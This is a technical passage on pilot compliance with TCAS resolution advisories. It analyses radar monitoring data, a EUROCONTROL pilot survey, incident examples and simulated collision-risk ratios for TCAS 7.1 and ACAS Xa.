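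Radar cannot separate these motives, which is one reason why the 24% of opposite responses around Boston is hard to interpret.

### Responses that go too far

Both scoring methods classify a response to a Climb or Descend RA as excessive if the vertical rate exceeds 2,200 ft/min. After an initial Level Off RA, the limit is 500 ft/min in the opposite direction, so if a crew must stop climbing and instead descends at 600 ft/min, its response is excessive.

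The table shows the excessive responses to initial RAs under Method A.

| RA | 8 seconds | 12 seconds | 16 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 4 of 148 (3%) | 7 of 91 (8%) | 7 of 42 (17%) |
| Descend | 5 of 122 (4%) | 3 of 88 (3%) | 3 of 39 (8%) |
| Level Off, to stop a descent | 22 of 353 (6%) | 33 of 320 (10%) | 51 of 282 (18%) |
| Level Off, to stop a climb | 15 of 406 (4%) | 51 of 375 (14%) | 77 of 342 (23%) |
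| All scored RAs | 46 of 1,032 (4.5%) | 94 of 875 (11%) | 138 of 706 (20%) |

The number of excessive responses tripled between 8 and 16 seconds, even though almost a third of the RAs ended in that time, so the shrinking sample alone does not explain the increase. The increase also depends little on the method, since Method B gives the same 46 cases at 8 seconds.

Most of the growth in excessive responses comes from crews who had responded promptly to Level Off RAs. Among the Level Off RAs that lasted at least 16 seconds, 78 responses were excessive at 12 seconds under Method B. Fifty-three of these crews had been following the RA correctly at 8 seconds, and the other 25 had already overshot. None of the 177 crews with a weak response at 8 seconds had overshot by 12 seconds, so late crews hurrying to catch up did not cause the growth, at least in that interval.

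A small timing error is enough to overshoot level flight. A pilot who stops a climb at 0.25 g and holds the manoeuvre about one second too long will be descending at 500 ft/min. The display also allows some descent. According to EUROCONTROL's ACAS II Bulletin *"Level off, level off" RA* (2014), the green arc for a climbing aircraft runs from level flight to a descent of 300 ft/min. Under the bulletin's guidance, pilots should keep the vertical speed as close to zero as possible, but a pilot who aims for the middle of the arc will descend at 150 ft/min.

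The altitude deviation depends on how far the crew exceeds the vertical speed limit, which the counts do not measure. Initial Level Off RAs lasted about 28 seconds on average. An aircraft that descends at 500 ft/min for the last 20 of those seconds loses about 170 ft, a modest deviation. At 1,500 ft/min it loses 500 ft, half the normal distance to the next flight level. The bulletin reports that some crews climbed or descended "at significant rates" after a Level Off RA, but gives no figures.

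The nine excessive responses to Climb and Descend RAs at 8 seconds are weaker evidence of overreaction, because all of them came from aircraft already moving in the required direction when the RA began, and some may already have exceeded the limit.

### Continuing after the RA weakens

Excessive responses are much more common when an RA changes. Michalski and Drozdowski scored 169 responses to second RAs at 8 seconds and found 65 (38%) excessive. Of those 65, 63 came after a Level Off RA, which was nearly always a weakening RA.

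Suppose a crew is climbing at 1,500 ft/min in response to a Climb RA, and the RA weakens to Level Off. If the aircraft is still climbing at more than 500 ft/min 8 seconds later, the response is excessive, because the crew has continued a manoeuvre it no longer needs. The response is not opposite, because the aircraft is still moving away from the threat.

The 8-second test is fair here, because a crew can begin a normal manoeuvre as late as 5.9 seconds after the change and still pass. The share of excessive responses to these Level Off RAs fell from 46% at 8 seconds to 21% at 12 seconds, so some crews were slow to level off rather than unwilling. Part of the fall could also come from the 26 RAs that ended between 8 and 12 seconds.

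Michalski and Drozdowski suggest that pilots hesitate to give up vertical speed because they want to be sure of enough separation. The display may also contribute, because in IATA/EUROCONTROL's table of RAs the red arc covers only descents once a Climb RA weakens. A crew that keeps climbing therefore leaves the green arc without entering the red. Michalski and Drozdowski's text describes the reverse, with further climb in the red, but their scores fit the IATA/EUROCONTROL table.

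The main danger of an excessive response is a conflict with a third aircraft. In an example in the ACAS II Bulletin, a controller's error leaves two aircraft at 32,000 ft on crossing paths. One crew follows a Descend RA, which weakens to Level Off 34 seconds later as the aircraft passes 31,300 ft. The crew levels off at 31,200 ft. Another 8 seconds at 1,500 ft/min would have taken the aircraft to 31,000 ft, where a third aircraft might be cruising.

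IATA and EUROCONTROL also warn that descending too fast near the ground could cause a collision with terrain. Radar is of little use for measuring the risk of injuries on board because it does not record forces in the cabin.

Monitoring provides little evidence of how often overshoots endanger a third aircraft. The bulletin says overreactions to Level Off RAs created the potential for further conflicts, but gives no count. Michalski and Drozdowski found no encounter involving more than two aircraft in over nine million flight hours, which suggests that three-aircraft emergencies are very rare. However, they identified encounters from RA messages, so their results would not include an overshoot that reduced normal separation from a third aircraft without triggering another RA.

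## When crews are less likely to respond

Crews respond least often when an RA would make them abandon a landing or leave an altitude they are holding. Radar can reveal these patterns, but it does not record what the crew saw or what the controller said, so researchers have to ask pilots why they stayed on their path. Pilots who admit to not following an RA most often say they could see the other aircraft.

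### Five factors in the American data

To find out how the 44% of American crews that failed the 400 ft/min test differed from the rest, Londner and Moss built a Bayesian network from their recordings. In this diagram, each node stands for one property of an encounter, and arrows link properties that vary together. Software tried different arrangements of arrows and scored how well each matched the data. The properties with arrows pointing directly at "pilot response" matter most, because once an analyst knows them, the rest of the diagram doesn't help predict the response.

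The software chose from eleven properties, including the type of aircraft, the class of airspace, the altitude band and the angle between the two flight paths. Arrows could only run forward in time, from the geometry of the encounter to the RA, the response and the outcome. This prevents absurd results, such as a response causing an RA, but the links are still correlations.

Five properties pointed directly at the response:

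| Factor | Relative influence | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Rate reversal | 0.31 | Response less likely when the RA opposes the aircraft's vertical motion |
| Parallel approach | 0.27 | Less likely when the two aircraft are approaching parallel runways |
| Climb or Descend | 0.15 | Less likely for a Climb RA |
| Horizontal distance | 0.14 | Less likely when the other aircraft is close |
| Vertical speed | 0.12 | Weak link, possibly a product of the 400 ft/min test |

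Londner and Moss found five factors partly because they allowed each node at most five direct influences, to keep the diagram simple. With a limit of eight, the software added a sixth factor, which was whether the other aircraft's transponder code showed it was flying under visual flight rules. Another search method kept only rate reversal, horizontal distance and vertical speed. Rate reversal came first or second in every version, but the order of the weaker factors means little.

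In Londner and Moss's model, altitude has no direct link to whether pilots respond, though it may have an effect through horizontal distance. Aircraft fly more slowly at low altitude, so they are closer together when TCAS issues the RA. Londner and Moss suggest that crews at low altitude are also more likely to see the traffic.

Away from parallel approaches, the network's lowest response probability for any combination of factors is 19%, for an aircraft descending at about 2,000 ft/min when it receives a Climb RA against nearby traffic. The highest is 99.9%, for an aircraft already descending at about 500 ft/min when it receives a Descend RA. That crew passes the 400 ft/min test without touching the controls, so the 99.9% figure is not evidence that pilots obey such RAs.

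### Approaches to parallel runways

Several of these factors tend to occur together. An aircraft on final approach is descending, so a Climb RA is also a rate reversal, and following it means abandoning the landing. On parallel approaches, 99% of the rate reversals were Climb RAs.

The table shows how often crews responded. The figures for encounters without a rate reversal are calculated from the others that Londner and Moss report.

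| Encounters | Rate reversal | No rate reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel approaches | 7% | about 82% |
| All others | 47% | about 68% |
| Whole sample | 29% | about 71% |

The response rate is 42 percentage points lower for rate reversals in the whole sample. Excluding parallel approaches reduces the gap to 21 points, so about half of the apparent effect comes from aircraft that were landing.

The remaining gap is also partly due to the test, which favours aircraft already moving in the right direction. A crew with a rate reversal must first stop the existing climb or descent. They have time to do this, since a standard pilot who is descending at 1,500 ft/min when the RA is issued will be climbing at 400 ft/min about 9 seconds later.

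Landing aircraft also widen the gap in response rates between Climb and Descend RAs. Crews responded to 44% of Climb RAs and 77% of Descend RAs, but this 33-point gap shrinks to 11 points away from parallel approaches. Londner and Moss suggest that the rate is lower for Climb RAs partly because more of them are rate reversals (34%, compared with 19% of Descend RAs, away from parallel approaches). If only rate reversals affected the response, however, the rates would be about 61% for Climb RAs and 64% for Descend RAs, so reversals can explain only about 3 of the 11 points.

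Parallel approaches made up 32% of the sample but 40% of the missing responses, and 92% of those missing responses were to Climb RAs. Londner and Moss consider the low response rate reasonable because abandoning a landing is disruptive, TCAS tends to alert unnecessarily on these approaches, and crews often have the other aircraft in sight. These explanations are plausible, but the radar data cannot show whether they are correct.

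### Aircraft already a safe distance apart

When the aircraft were not on parallel approaches, crews that did not respond were unusually likely to pass about 500 or 1,000 ft above or below the other aircraft, which are standard spacings in American airspace. Many of these crews were probably flying at altitudes that the rules required or a controller had assigned.

Such encounters made up nearly three quarters of the American RAs that Olszta and Olson examined. In 51% of all RAs, both aircraft were in level flight, 500 ft apart. Above 18,000 ft, where American rules do not allow visual flight, no RAs involved 500 ft spacing, and 71% came from aircraft levelling off 1,000 ft apart.

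Only 15 to 20% of the RAs between normally spaced aircraft were Climb or Descend RAs. Since those two types made up about 35% of all American RAs, roughly 30 to 40% of Climb and Descend RAs occurred between aircraft that passed at a normal distance. This count does not include crews that moved beyond the normal distance by following their RA.

ICAO calls an RA unnecessary if there was no risk of collision. A crew that stays level 500 ft above a light aircraft after a Climb RA has not complied, but it has kept a separation that American procedures treat as safe. The same decision would be dangerous if the light aircraft began to climb. A compliance rate measures how reliably crews follow RAs, and many of the failures it counts occurred in encounters that never came close to a collision.

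### Climbing, descending or level

The gap in compliance between rate reversals and other RAs is much smaller in Europe. Michalski and Drozdowski grouped RAs by the aircraft's vertical motion when the RA began, counting rates within 100 ft/min of zero as level. The table shows the Method B scores at 8 seconds.

| Aircraft's motion | Climb RA followed | Descend RA followed | No response, both types |
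|---|---|---|---|
| Already in the direction of the RA | 29 of 73 (40%) | 29 of 78 (37%) | 30 of 151 (20%) |
| Level | 2 of 22 (9%) | 0 of 16 | 24 of 38 (63%) |
| Opposite to the RA (rate reversal) | 13 of 53 (25%) | 12 of 28 (43%) | 9 of 81 (11%) |

Crews followed 38% of Climb and Descend RAs that matched the aircraft's motion and 31% of those that required a rate reversal, a difference that chance could easily produce. Michalski and Drozdowski conclude that compliance seems better when the RA matches the aircraft's motion. This was true of Climb RAs, but crews followed Descend RAs slightly more often when they were climbing than when they were already descending.

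Only 2 of the 38 crews in level flight followed the RA, and nearly two thirds made no detectable response. Chance cannot explain this result. A level aircraft has usually reached its assigned altitude, so the crew must deviate from its clearance to follow a Climb or Descend RA. Some crews may have decided that the other aircraft would level off before it reached them. Imprecise altitude data could also account for part of the result, because it makes a climb or descent from level flight hard to detect within 8 seconds.

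The American figures cannot confirm this pattern because the group without a rate reversal includes both level aircraft and those already moving in the advised direction. The American and European scoring rules also treat rate reversals differently. In Europe, 44 of the 81 crews with a rate reversal responded weakly, and the American test would probably count some of them as not responding.

### Operators and aircraft types

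Under Method B, airline crews followed 59% of their RAs and business aircraft crews followed 40%. The table shows that the types of RA they received do not fully explain the difference.

| Operator | RAs | All followed | Climb and Descend followed | Level Off followed | No response to Climb or Descend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | 763 | 59% | 34% | 67% | 15% |
| Business aircraft | 185 | 40% | 25% | 47% | 38% |
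| Cargo | 35 | 51% | 0 of 4 | 58% | 1 of 4 |
| Military and other | 46 | 41% | 29% | 55% | 54% |

Business crews were less likely than airline crews to follow Level Off RAs, and more than twice as likely to make no detectable response to a Climb or Descend RA. Both differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Training, company rules, airspace or the kind of traffic the crews met could explain them, but the data don't separate these factors. The cargo and military samples are too small for firm comparisons.

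The aircraft's country of registration made little difference. Crews followed 55% of RAs in aircraft from member states of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and 52% in aircraft from elsewhere.

Crews of Embraer regional jets followed RAs most often, at 72%, compared with 61% for the Airbus A320 family and 54% for the Boeing 737-800 and -900. But 86% of the Embraer RAs were Level Off RAs, which crews of all aircraft types follow more often. With the same mix of RAs, the A320 rate would have been 67%, so the mix accounts for about half of the difference between the Embraer and the A320.

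The mix of RA types also explains much of the lowest compliance rate, that of Beechcraft turboprops. Their crews followed only 3 of 14 RAs, but 10 of the 14 were Climb or Descend RAs. The mix does not explain the 30% rate for Cessna business jets, whose crews followed only 10 of 36 Level Off RAs. Michalski and Drozdowski warn that the samples for both types are too small to tell whether the low rates reflect chance or a systematic problem.

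### Low altitude

Michalski and Drozdowski found that crews failed to follow RAs at higher altitudes as well as low ones. They argue that this contradicts a common belief in aviation that pilots disregard RAs mainly at low altitude, where aircraft are slower and closer together and crews can more easily see the traffic. Their altitude table uses only Method A, combines Climb and Descend RAs at 8 seconds, and leaves out nine excessive responses.

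| Approximate altitude | RAs | Followed | Too weak | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3,000 ft | 20 | 5 (25%) | 8 (40%) | 7 (35%) |
| 3,000–10,000 ft | 87 | 24 (28%) | 44 (51%) | 17 (20%) |
| 10,000–18,000 ft | 30 | 9 (30%) | 18 (60%) | 3 (10%) |
| 18,000–29,000 ft | 65 | 15 (23%) | 44 (68%) | 4 (6%) |
| Above 29,000 ft | 68 | 11 (16%) | 50 (74%) | 2 (3%) |

Crews followed 27% of these RAs below 10,000 ft and 21% above it. They followed Level Off RAs slightly more often above 10,000 ft (44%) than below it (38%).

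The kind of failure changes with altitude. Below 10,000 ft, where many aircraft were probably landing, 22% were moving against their Climb or Descend RA, compared with 6% higher up. At high altitude, nearly all the failures were in the "too weak" category, which includes both weak responses and no response. The table therefore shows that crews do not fly RAs well at high altitude, but not whether they deliberately ignore more of them at low altitude.

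### What pilots say

Deliberate decisions are easier to study by asking pilots. EUROCONTROL surveyed pilots in 2017 because earlier estimates of the share of RAs that crews fail to follow ranged from 1% to 35%. The online survey was voluntary and anonymous, with support from IATA and several airlines. Its 55 questions covered pilots' recent RAs, flying experience and training. Pilots who had followed their RAs described one of them, while those who had been unable to follow an RA, or had not followed it precisely, described that event and gave the reason.

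Of the 3,800 pilots who took part, 1,387 had experienced an RA in the previous five years. Among the 1,321 who went on to the next questions, 194 (15%) had been involved in at least one RA that the crew did not or could not follow precisely. This 15% is a share of pilots, not of RAs as stated earlier. EUROCONTROL estimates the share of RAs at about 11%, and notes that pilots may be reluctant to report breaches of the rules.

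In 46% of these events the crew made no manoeuvre. It manoeuvred too little in 35%, too much in 13%, and in the direction opposite to the RA in 6%.

The survey collected 131 reasons:

| Reason | Answers |
|---|---|
| Saw the other aircraft, or was avoiding it visually | 59 (45%) |
| RA ended before the crew could respond | 20 (15%) |
| Close to the ground | 14 (11%) |
| Did not trust TCAS | 6 (5%) |
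| Parallel approaches or closely spaced runways | 6 (5%) |
| Contradictory instruction from the controller | 5 (4%) |
| Heard the other pilot responding | 4 (3%) |
| Other reasons | 17 (13%) |

EUROCONTROL also reports that visual contact accounts for more than 70% of RAs not followed "without a valid reason". It excluded from that figure 50 answers giving reasons it considered potentially legitimate, such as closeness to the ground, very short RAs and parallel approaches. It also excluded pilots who did not trust TCAS, which is a generous reading of the rules. However, some of the visual decisions that EUROCONTROL counts as invalid would be acceptable under American guidance. The 45% figure does not depend on these judgements.

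The survey gives more support than the radar data to the belief that crews are less likely to follow RAs at low altitude. Of the unfollowed RAs that pilots described, 46% occurred below 3,000 ft, compared with 13.5% of the followed ones. Visual contact was the reason for half of the unfollowed RAs below 3,000 ft, but for only 6 of the 26 above 20,000 ft. The survey and the European radar results are compatible if pilots knowingly disregard RAs mostly near the ground but fly them too gently at any altitude, often without realising it.

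The same distinction may explain why survey and radar results differ on whether the type of RA affects compliance. In the survey, Climb RAs made up 34% of both the followed and the unfollowed RAs, and Descend RAs 19% of both, so EUROCONTROL concluded that the type has no effect. In radar data, where unintentionally weak responses also count as noncompliance, the type has a large effect.

Pilots had been flying at least partly by hand before 41% of the unfollowed RAs and 30% of the followed ones, but this could simply be because they fly by hand more often near the ground. A preceding traffic advisory (TA) made no significant difference.

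The simulator study *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) found that pilots complied fully in only 68% of runs, although on average they complied for 96.6% of the RA's duration. Most departures from the RA were therefore brief, unlike those of the European crews who had still not responded after 12 seconds. A training programme had a significant effect but changes to the traffic display did not, so a poor picture of the traffic was probably not the main cause of non-compliance. Londner and Moss cite the study to support the view that pilots comply more readily when an RA does not conflict with their current vertical speed.

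### When the crew's own judgement was wrong

*TCAS RA Survey*, an online summary of the EUROCONTROL study, describes a November 2011 incident in which a Finnair Boeing 757 crew received a Climb RA but continued a descent that the controller had cleared by mistake. The crew reported keeping the other aircraft, also a 757, in sight throughout. The other crew had correctly begun to descend, and TCAS then had to reverse that crew's RA to a climb.

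In June 2011, a Hahn Air business jet over Switzerland received a Climb RA, but its crew followed a controller's clearance to descend. The jet passed within 50 ft vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of an Airbus A319, and neither crew saw the other aircraft. Both of the jet's pilots were experienced managers at the company, and the investigation found no explanation for their decision.

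The traffic display can also mislead a crew. EUROCONTROL describes a Boeing 777 crew that received a Descend RA against a business jet climbing from below. The RA required the 777 to cross the business jet's altitude, and the captain feared that descending would bring the two closer together. The crew levelled off instead, and the two aircraft passed 100 to 200 ft apart vertically and half a nautical mile horizontally.

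In another of EUROCONTROL's cases, the crew of a BAe 125 business jet on approach saw a Cessna 152 ahead and ignored a Climb RA. They had not noticed that the Cessna was descending too. TCAS reversed the RA 13 seconds later, and the aircraft passed at the same height, 0.2 nautical miles apart. If the crew had followed the first RA, the vertical distance would have been more than 250 ft.

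## What the gap does to collision risk

In American simulations of TCAS version 7.1, a near mid-air collision (NMAC) is about six times as likely when one of two crews ignores its RAs as when both crews follow them. If neither crew responds, TCAS gives no protection. European radar recordings suggest that aircraft pass closer together after poor responses to Climb and Descend RAs, but the recordings contain too few close encounters to measure the risk.

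### How far apart aircraft passed

Michalski and Drozdowski calculated the vertical miss distance (VMD), the height difference at CPA, for the closest encounters in their data. In these, the aircraft passed less than 1,000 ft apart vertically and less than 1 nautical mile apart horizontally. They included only aircraft that received a single RA lasting at least 8 seconds, and left out excessive responses. The table shows the mean VMD for each Method A score, with the number of cases in brackets.

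| RA | Followed | Not followed | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 643 ft (1) | 331 ft (11) | 268 ft (8) |
| Descend | 407 ft (4) | 295 ft (12) | 60 ft (2) |
| Level Off, to stop a descent | 688 ft (17) | 565 ft (3) | 637 ft (13) |
| Level Off, to stop a climb | 615 ft (6) | 836 ft (3) | 872 ft (7) |

For Climb and Descend RAs, the worse the response, the closer the aircraft passed. Under Method B, the mean vertical miss distance for Descend RAs was 336 ft in the three cases with a weak response and 250 ft in the nine with no response.

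These averages come from only a handful of encounters. The 60 ft average for opposite responses to Descend RAs comes from two aircraft, which passed 50 ft and 69 ft from the other traffic. All four crews that followed a Descend RA passed at least 327 ft away. If the response made no difference, the two opposite cases would still be the closest of these six by chance one time in 15. The 12 "not followed" cases ranged from 50 to 646 ft, so some of those crews passed further away than any crew that followed a Descend RA.

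For Climb and Descend RAs combined, none of the five crews that followed their RA passed within 300 ft vertically of the other aircraft, while at least five of the other 33 passed within 100 ft. The passes within 100 ft were not necessarily near mid-air collisions (NMACs), because the aircraft could have been up to a nautical mile apart horizontally.

Excluding encounters with a second RA also affects the comparison. A Climb RA may weaken to Level Off after a good response, which removes the encounter from the sample and may be why so few followed RAs remain. But the exclusion also removes encounters in which a poor response made TCAS strengthen or reverse the RA, and these may have been among the most dangerous. Michalski and Drozdowski note that a full safety assessment would also need an estimate of how far apart the aircraft would have passed without TCAS. FlightGlobal reported that EUROCONTROL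 considered the study "not well placed" to determine directly whether safety suffered.

For Level Off RAs that stop a climb, crews scored as responding in the opposite direction passed furthest from the other aircraft. This does not mean that ignoring the RA is safer, because a late level-off often counts as opposite under Method A but usually still leaves nearly the 1,000 ft the controller planned. The closest point of approach can also come long after the RA, when the vertical miss distance no longer depends on the crew's response.

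The 1,000 ft limit probably adds to the distortion because it excludes some of the best results of prompt responses. A crew that responds promptly and levels off 300 ft below its assigned level passes 1,300 ft below the other aircraft and drops out of the sample, while a crew that continues to its assigned level and passes 950 ft below stays in.

### Simulating the same encounter with different responses

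A simulation avoids these problems because it can repeat an encounter exactly and change only the pilot's response. Analysts usually express the result as a risk ratio:

risk ratio = probability of an NMAC with TCAS ÷ probability of an NMAC without it

Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, calculated risk ratios for American airspace at Lincoln Laboratory. A risk ratio of 10% means that TCAS removes 90% of the NMACs. They generated 500,000 artificial encounters from a statistical model, which was built from 393,077 real encounters in 24 million flight hours of radar data, and weighted each by how often it would occur. They then ran the encounters with different equipment and with simulated pilots who either followed the standard response or ignored every RA.

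| Encounter, version 7.1 | Risk ratio | NMACs TCAS did not prevent | NMACs that occurred only with TCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both crews respond | 1.59% | 1.28% | 0.31% |
| One crew does not respond | 9.61% | 5.34% | 4.27% |
| Other aircraft has no TCAS | 12.29% | Not given | Not given |

A response from just one crew removes about 90% of the near mid-air collisions (NMACs). But the missing response also creates NMACs that would not otherwise have happened, and these become about 14 times as common. TCAS can direct the responding crew into the path of an aircraft that should have moved away, so ignoring an RA also endangers a crew that followed its own.

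The risk ratio is higher against an aircraft without TCAS than against one whose crew ignores its advisories, even though neither manoeuvres. This may be partly because the aircraft without TCAS reported their altitude in 100 ft steps, while the others used 25 ft steps, which make vertical speed easier to estimate.

The figures depend heavily on the airspace. Earlier Lincoln Laboratory simulations with a European encounter model gave 2.0% when both crews responded, 20.2% when one did not and 22.1% against an aircraft without TCAS. Espindle and colleagues attribute much of the difference to vertical movement. In the American model, 60 to 75% of aircraft fly level, compared with 35 to 55% in the European one, and an aircraft's path is harder for TCAS to predict when its vertical speed is changing.

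Encounters are rarer in European airspace, so its higher risk ratio does not mean that it is more dangerous. The American model has one encounter every 61 flight hours and the European model one every 431. If one crew failed to respond in every encounter, there would be an NMAC about every 206,000 flight hours in the American model and about every 770,000 in the European one.

### When neither crew responds

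With compliance as low as the monitoring studies report, both crews will sometimes fail to respond. The aircraft then fly exactly as they would have done without TCAS, so the risk ratio is 100%. If each crew responds with probability *r*, independently of the other, the American figures combine as follows:

risk ratio = *r*² × 1.59% + 2*r*(1 − *r*) × 9.61% + (1 − *r*)² × 100%

| Response rate | Risk ratio | Part due to neither crew responding |
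|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6% | 0 |
| 90% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| 80% | 8.1% | 4.0% |
| 62% | 19.6% | 14.4% |

The last row uses the response rate that Londner and Moss found for Climb and Descend RAs away from parallel approaches. At that rate, only 14% of encounters get no response from either crew, but those encounters account for nearly three quarters of the remaining risk.

Validation studies of collision-avoidance systems normally leave out the case where neither crew responds, according to *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (2023), a study from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. These validation studies take a weighted average of the results when both crews respond and when only one does. At a response rate of 62%, that method would give a risk ratio of 4.6% instead of 19.6%.

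The 19.6% figure is an illustration rather than an estimate of the real risk, because it applies a rate for Climb and Descend RAs to every encounter and assumes the two crews decide independently. If the crews can see each other, for example, both may be more likely to stay on their paths.

### Why an average response rate understates the risk

Applying one response rate to every encounter also hides differences between encounters. Londner and Moss tested how much this matters by simulating 3,976,080 encounters with four models of the pilot. Two of the models treat encounters that begin with a Climb or Descend RA separately, because Londner and Moss had radar data only for those.

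| Model | Response rate if the first corrective RA is Climb or Descend | Response rate in other encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Every crew responds | 100% | 100% |
| One average for all encounters | 86% | 86% |
| Average by type of RA | 66% | 100% |
| Individual rate for each encounter | Depends on the geometry, 66% on average | 100% |

In the fourth model, each crew's probability of responding came from the Bayesian network, with no encounter treated as a parallel approach. Crews that responded used the standard delay and acceleration.

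The risk ratio rose from each model to the next, whether or not the other aircraft had TCAS. Londner and Moss published the ratios only as a chart, so their order is more useful than their exact sizes. The second model's 86% looks too low. They report that encounters beginning with a Climb or Descend RA made up about 20% of the set when weighted by likelihood, which would give an average of 93%. That higher average would have lowered the second model's risk ratio and widened the gap between it and the more detailed models.

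The third and fourth models have the same average response rate, so the difference between them comes only from which crews respond. Suppose, for example, that dangerous and mild encounters are equally common. In a dangerous encounter, the chance of an NMAC is 10% if the crew ignores the RA and 1% if it responds. In a mild one, the chance is 1% if the crew ignores the RA and zero if it responds. Crews respond to 40% of the RAs in dangerous encounters and 92% in mild ones, which averages 66%.

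If every crew is given the average rate of 66%, the overall chance of an NMAC is 2.2%. With the actual rates it is 3.2%, nearly half as much again, because the missing responses are concentrated where they do the most harm. In general:

true risk = risk at the average rate − covariance of response rate and benefit

The benefit here is how much a crew's response reduces the chance of an NMAC. If crews respond less often where the benefit is greater, the covariance is negative and using the average response rate understates the risk. Londner and Moss found this pattern in their simulations. The benefit was larger in encounters where the 66% average overestimated the crew's response than in those where it underestimated it.

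The result depends on whether crews would behave the same way in a dangerous encounter. Londner and Moss estimated their response rates from radar recordings, most of which show relatively safe encounters, and applied them to simulated encounters that often end in an NMAC unless someone manoeuvres. Two encounters can have the same distance, vertical speed and RA but look different from the cockpit. A crew that ignored an RA because it could see the other aircraft passing safely might have responded to the same RA if that aircraft had been on a collision course.

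### How much an ignored RA matters

Londner and Moss also object to treating compliance rates as measures of danger, because many RAs occur between aircraft that would pass at a normal distance anyway.

The American encounter model gives a sense of scale. Espindle and colleagues selected encounters with criteria that roughly matched those TCAS uses to issue an RA. Without TCAS, only about 3 in 1,000 of them would have ended in an NMAC. Combining that with the risk ratios gives the average cost of a missing response:

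- If one crew responds and the other does not, there is one extra NMAC in about 4,000 encounters.
- If neither crew responds, there is one extra NMAC in about 330 encounters.

EUROCONTROL's study of the Level Off RA assumed that one in ten NMACs ends in a collision. At that rate, a single crew's failure to respond would lead to a collision about once in 40,000 encounters, so a pilot could ignore every RA in a career without seeing any harm result.

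This is why mid-air collisions between airliners can be very rare even with a response rate of 56%. The missing responses still carry risk, because a small risk per encounter adds up across a large airspace. In the American model, an NMAC would occur about every 20,000 flight hours without TCAS. The crew also has to decide within seconds, before it can know whether the encounter is harmless.

A better measure of the danger would be the pilot response rate in encounters that would have ended in a near mid-air collision (NMAC) without a response. Radar monitoring cannot determine this rate because such encounters are rare and the response changes how they end.

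### Late responses and missing ones

Most simulations give the responding pilot exactly the standard delay. SESAR Joint Undertaking's 2011 *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA* includes a set that varied it. These simulations were meant to test autopilots that fly RAs, but they also show how sensitive the risk is to delay. The table gives the risk ratios with a 0.25 g manoeuvre when every aircraft with TCAS has such an autopilot.

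| Delay | Every crew lets the autopilot respond | 20% of crews still do not follow RAs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 11.6% | 30.3% |
| 4 s | 12.5% | 30.9% |
| 5 s | 15.5% | 33.0% |
| 7 s | 22.9% | 38.6% |

If every pilot responds, increasing the delay from 5 to 7 seconds raises the collision risk by almost half. But the risk is lower if everyone responds after 7 seconds than if 80% respond after 3. When 80% respond after 5 seconds, getting the other 20% to respond too cuts the risk by 53%, while getting the 80% to respond 2 seconds sooner cuts it by only 8%.

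These ratios are higher than Lincoln Laboratory's partly because they include encounters with aircraft that have no TCAS. They also overstate the effect of a slow response to the initial RA, because the simulated autopilot was just as slow to respond to increase and reversal RAs, rather than responding in the standard 2.5 seconds.

Differences in acceleration had a smaller effect than delay. When every crew responded after 5 seconds, the risk ratio was 17.6% at 0.20 g and 14.5% at 0.30 g. In simulations of ordinary manual flying, the analysts replaced the standard response with a more realistic mix of responses, with vertical speeds from 730 to 3,900 ft/min and accelerations below 0.25 g. This raised the risk ratio only from 32.3% to 33.2%, with 20% of pilots not responding in either case.

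The small increase suggests that failing to respond raises collision risk much more than responding imperfectly. This pattern may not hold for the European crews in Michalski and Drozdowski's data, because their responses to Climb and Descend RAs were very often weak. The simulation also included pilots who climbed or descended much faster than required, and the extra separation they gained would have offset some of the separation lost to weak responses.

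### Designing for a crew that does not respond

TCAS version 7.1 revised the reversal logic, under change proposal CP112E, because one crew's failure to follow its advisory could defeat the other crew's correct response.

European modelling had revealed the weakness in early 2000, more than two years before Überlingen. Engineers believe it also contributed to a near-collision between a Boeing 747 and a DC-10 over Japan in January 2001 that injured people on board. Monitoring in Europe, Japan and the United States later found more cases.

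| Risk ratio when one crew does not respond | Version 7.0 | With the new reversal logic |
|---|---|---|
| European encounter model | 23.1% | 20.2% |
| American encounter model | 9.85% | 9.61% |

The European figures cover only CP112E, while the American ones also include the change to the Level Off RA. Nearly all of the American improvement came from a fall in NMACs that occur only with TCAS. In those encounters, the reversal logic works as intended by replacing an instruction that the other aircraft's behaviour has made dangerous for the responding crew. When version 7.1 changed the VMD in these encounters, the VMD increased 91% of the time.

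CP112E reduces the risk much less than a response from the second crew would. In the European model, it removed about 14% of the extra risk caused by one crew not responding to its RAs. If that crew had followed them, the risk ratio would have fallen to 2.0%.

### Uncertain pilots and ACAS X

The developers of ACAS X replaced the fixed 5-second response with probabilistic models of the pilot's response and the aircraft's movement. They assigned penalties to close approaches and to different kinds of alert, then used dynamic programming, an optimisation method, to find the action with the best expected result in each situation.

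An RA that works only if the pilot responds promptly can be a worse choice than one that leaves more room for a late response. But the choice depends on the pilot model. Londner and Moss note that existing models, including those with an uncertain delay, treat every encounter alike. A system designed with such a model might choose a Descend RA because the model predicts more separation, even though a real crew would be more likely to follow a Climb RA.

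EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) compared ACAS Xa with TCAS version 7.1 in simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. ACAS Xa reduced collision risk by 16 to 24% when pilots followed their RAs and by about 47% when one pilot did not. It also issued about 60% fewer RAs. TCAS was slightly more effective between 5,000 and 13,500 ft when both aircraft had a collision-avoidance system and both crews responded.

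A 47% reduction is much larger than the gain from CP112E, but it does not make up for a missing response. If it applied to the 20.2% risk ratio from the older European model, the ratio would still be about 11%, roughly five times that for two responding crews with TCAS. The simulated pilots either followed the standard response or did nothing, so the comparison does not test late or uneven responses. It also cannot show whether crews would follow more of their RAs if they received fewer unnecessary ones.

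The Dutch study did test variable responses, using a development version of ACAS Xa. It simulated encounters at about 12,000 ft, with and without turns and changes of vertical speed, and ran each one 20 times with random sensor errors and pilot responses. The simulated pilots took an average of 5 seconds to respond to an initial RA, and the delay varied from pilot to pilot. Flight recorder data from 79 RAs at four European airlines between 2002 and 2004 showed similar delays, with an average of about 5 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds.

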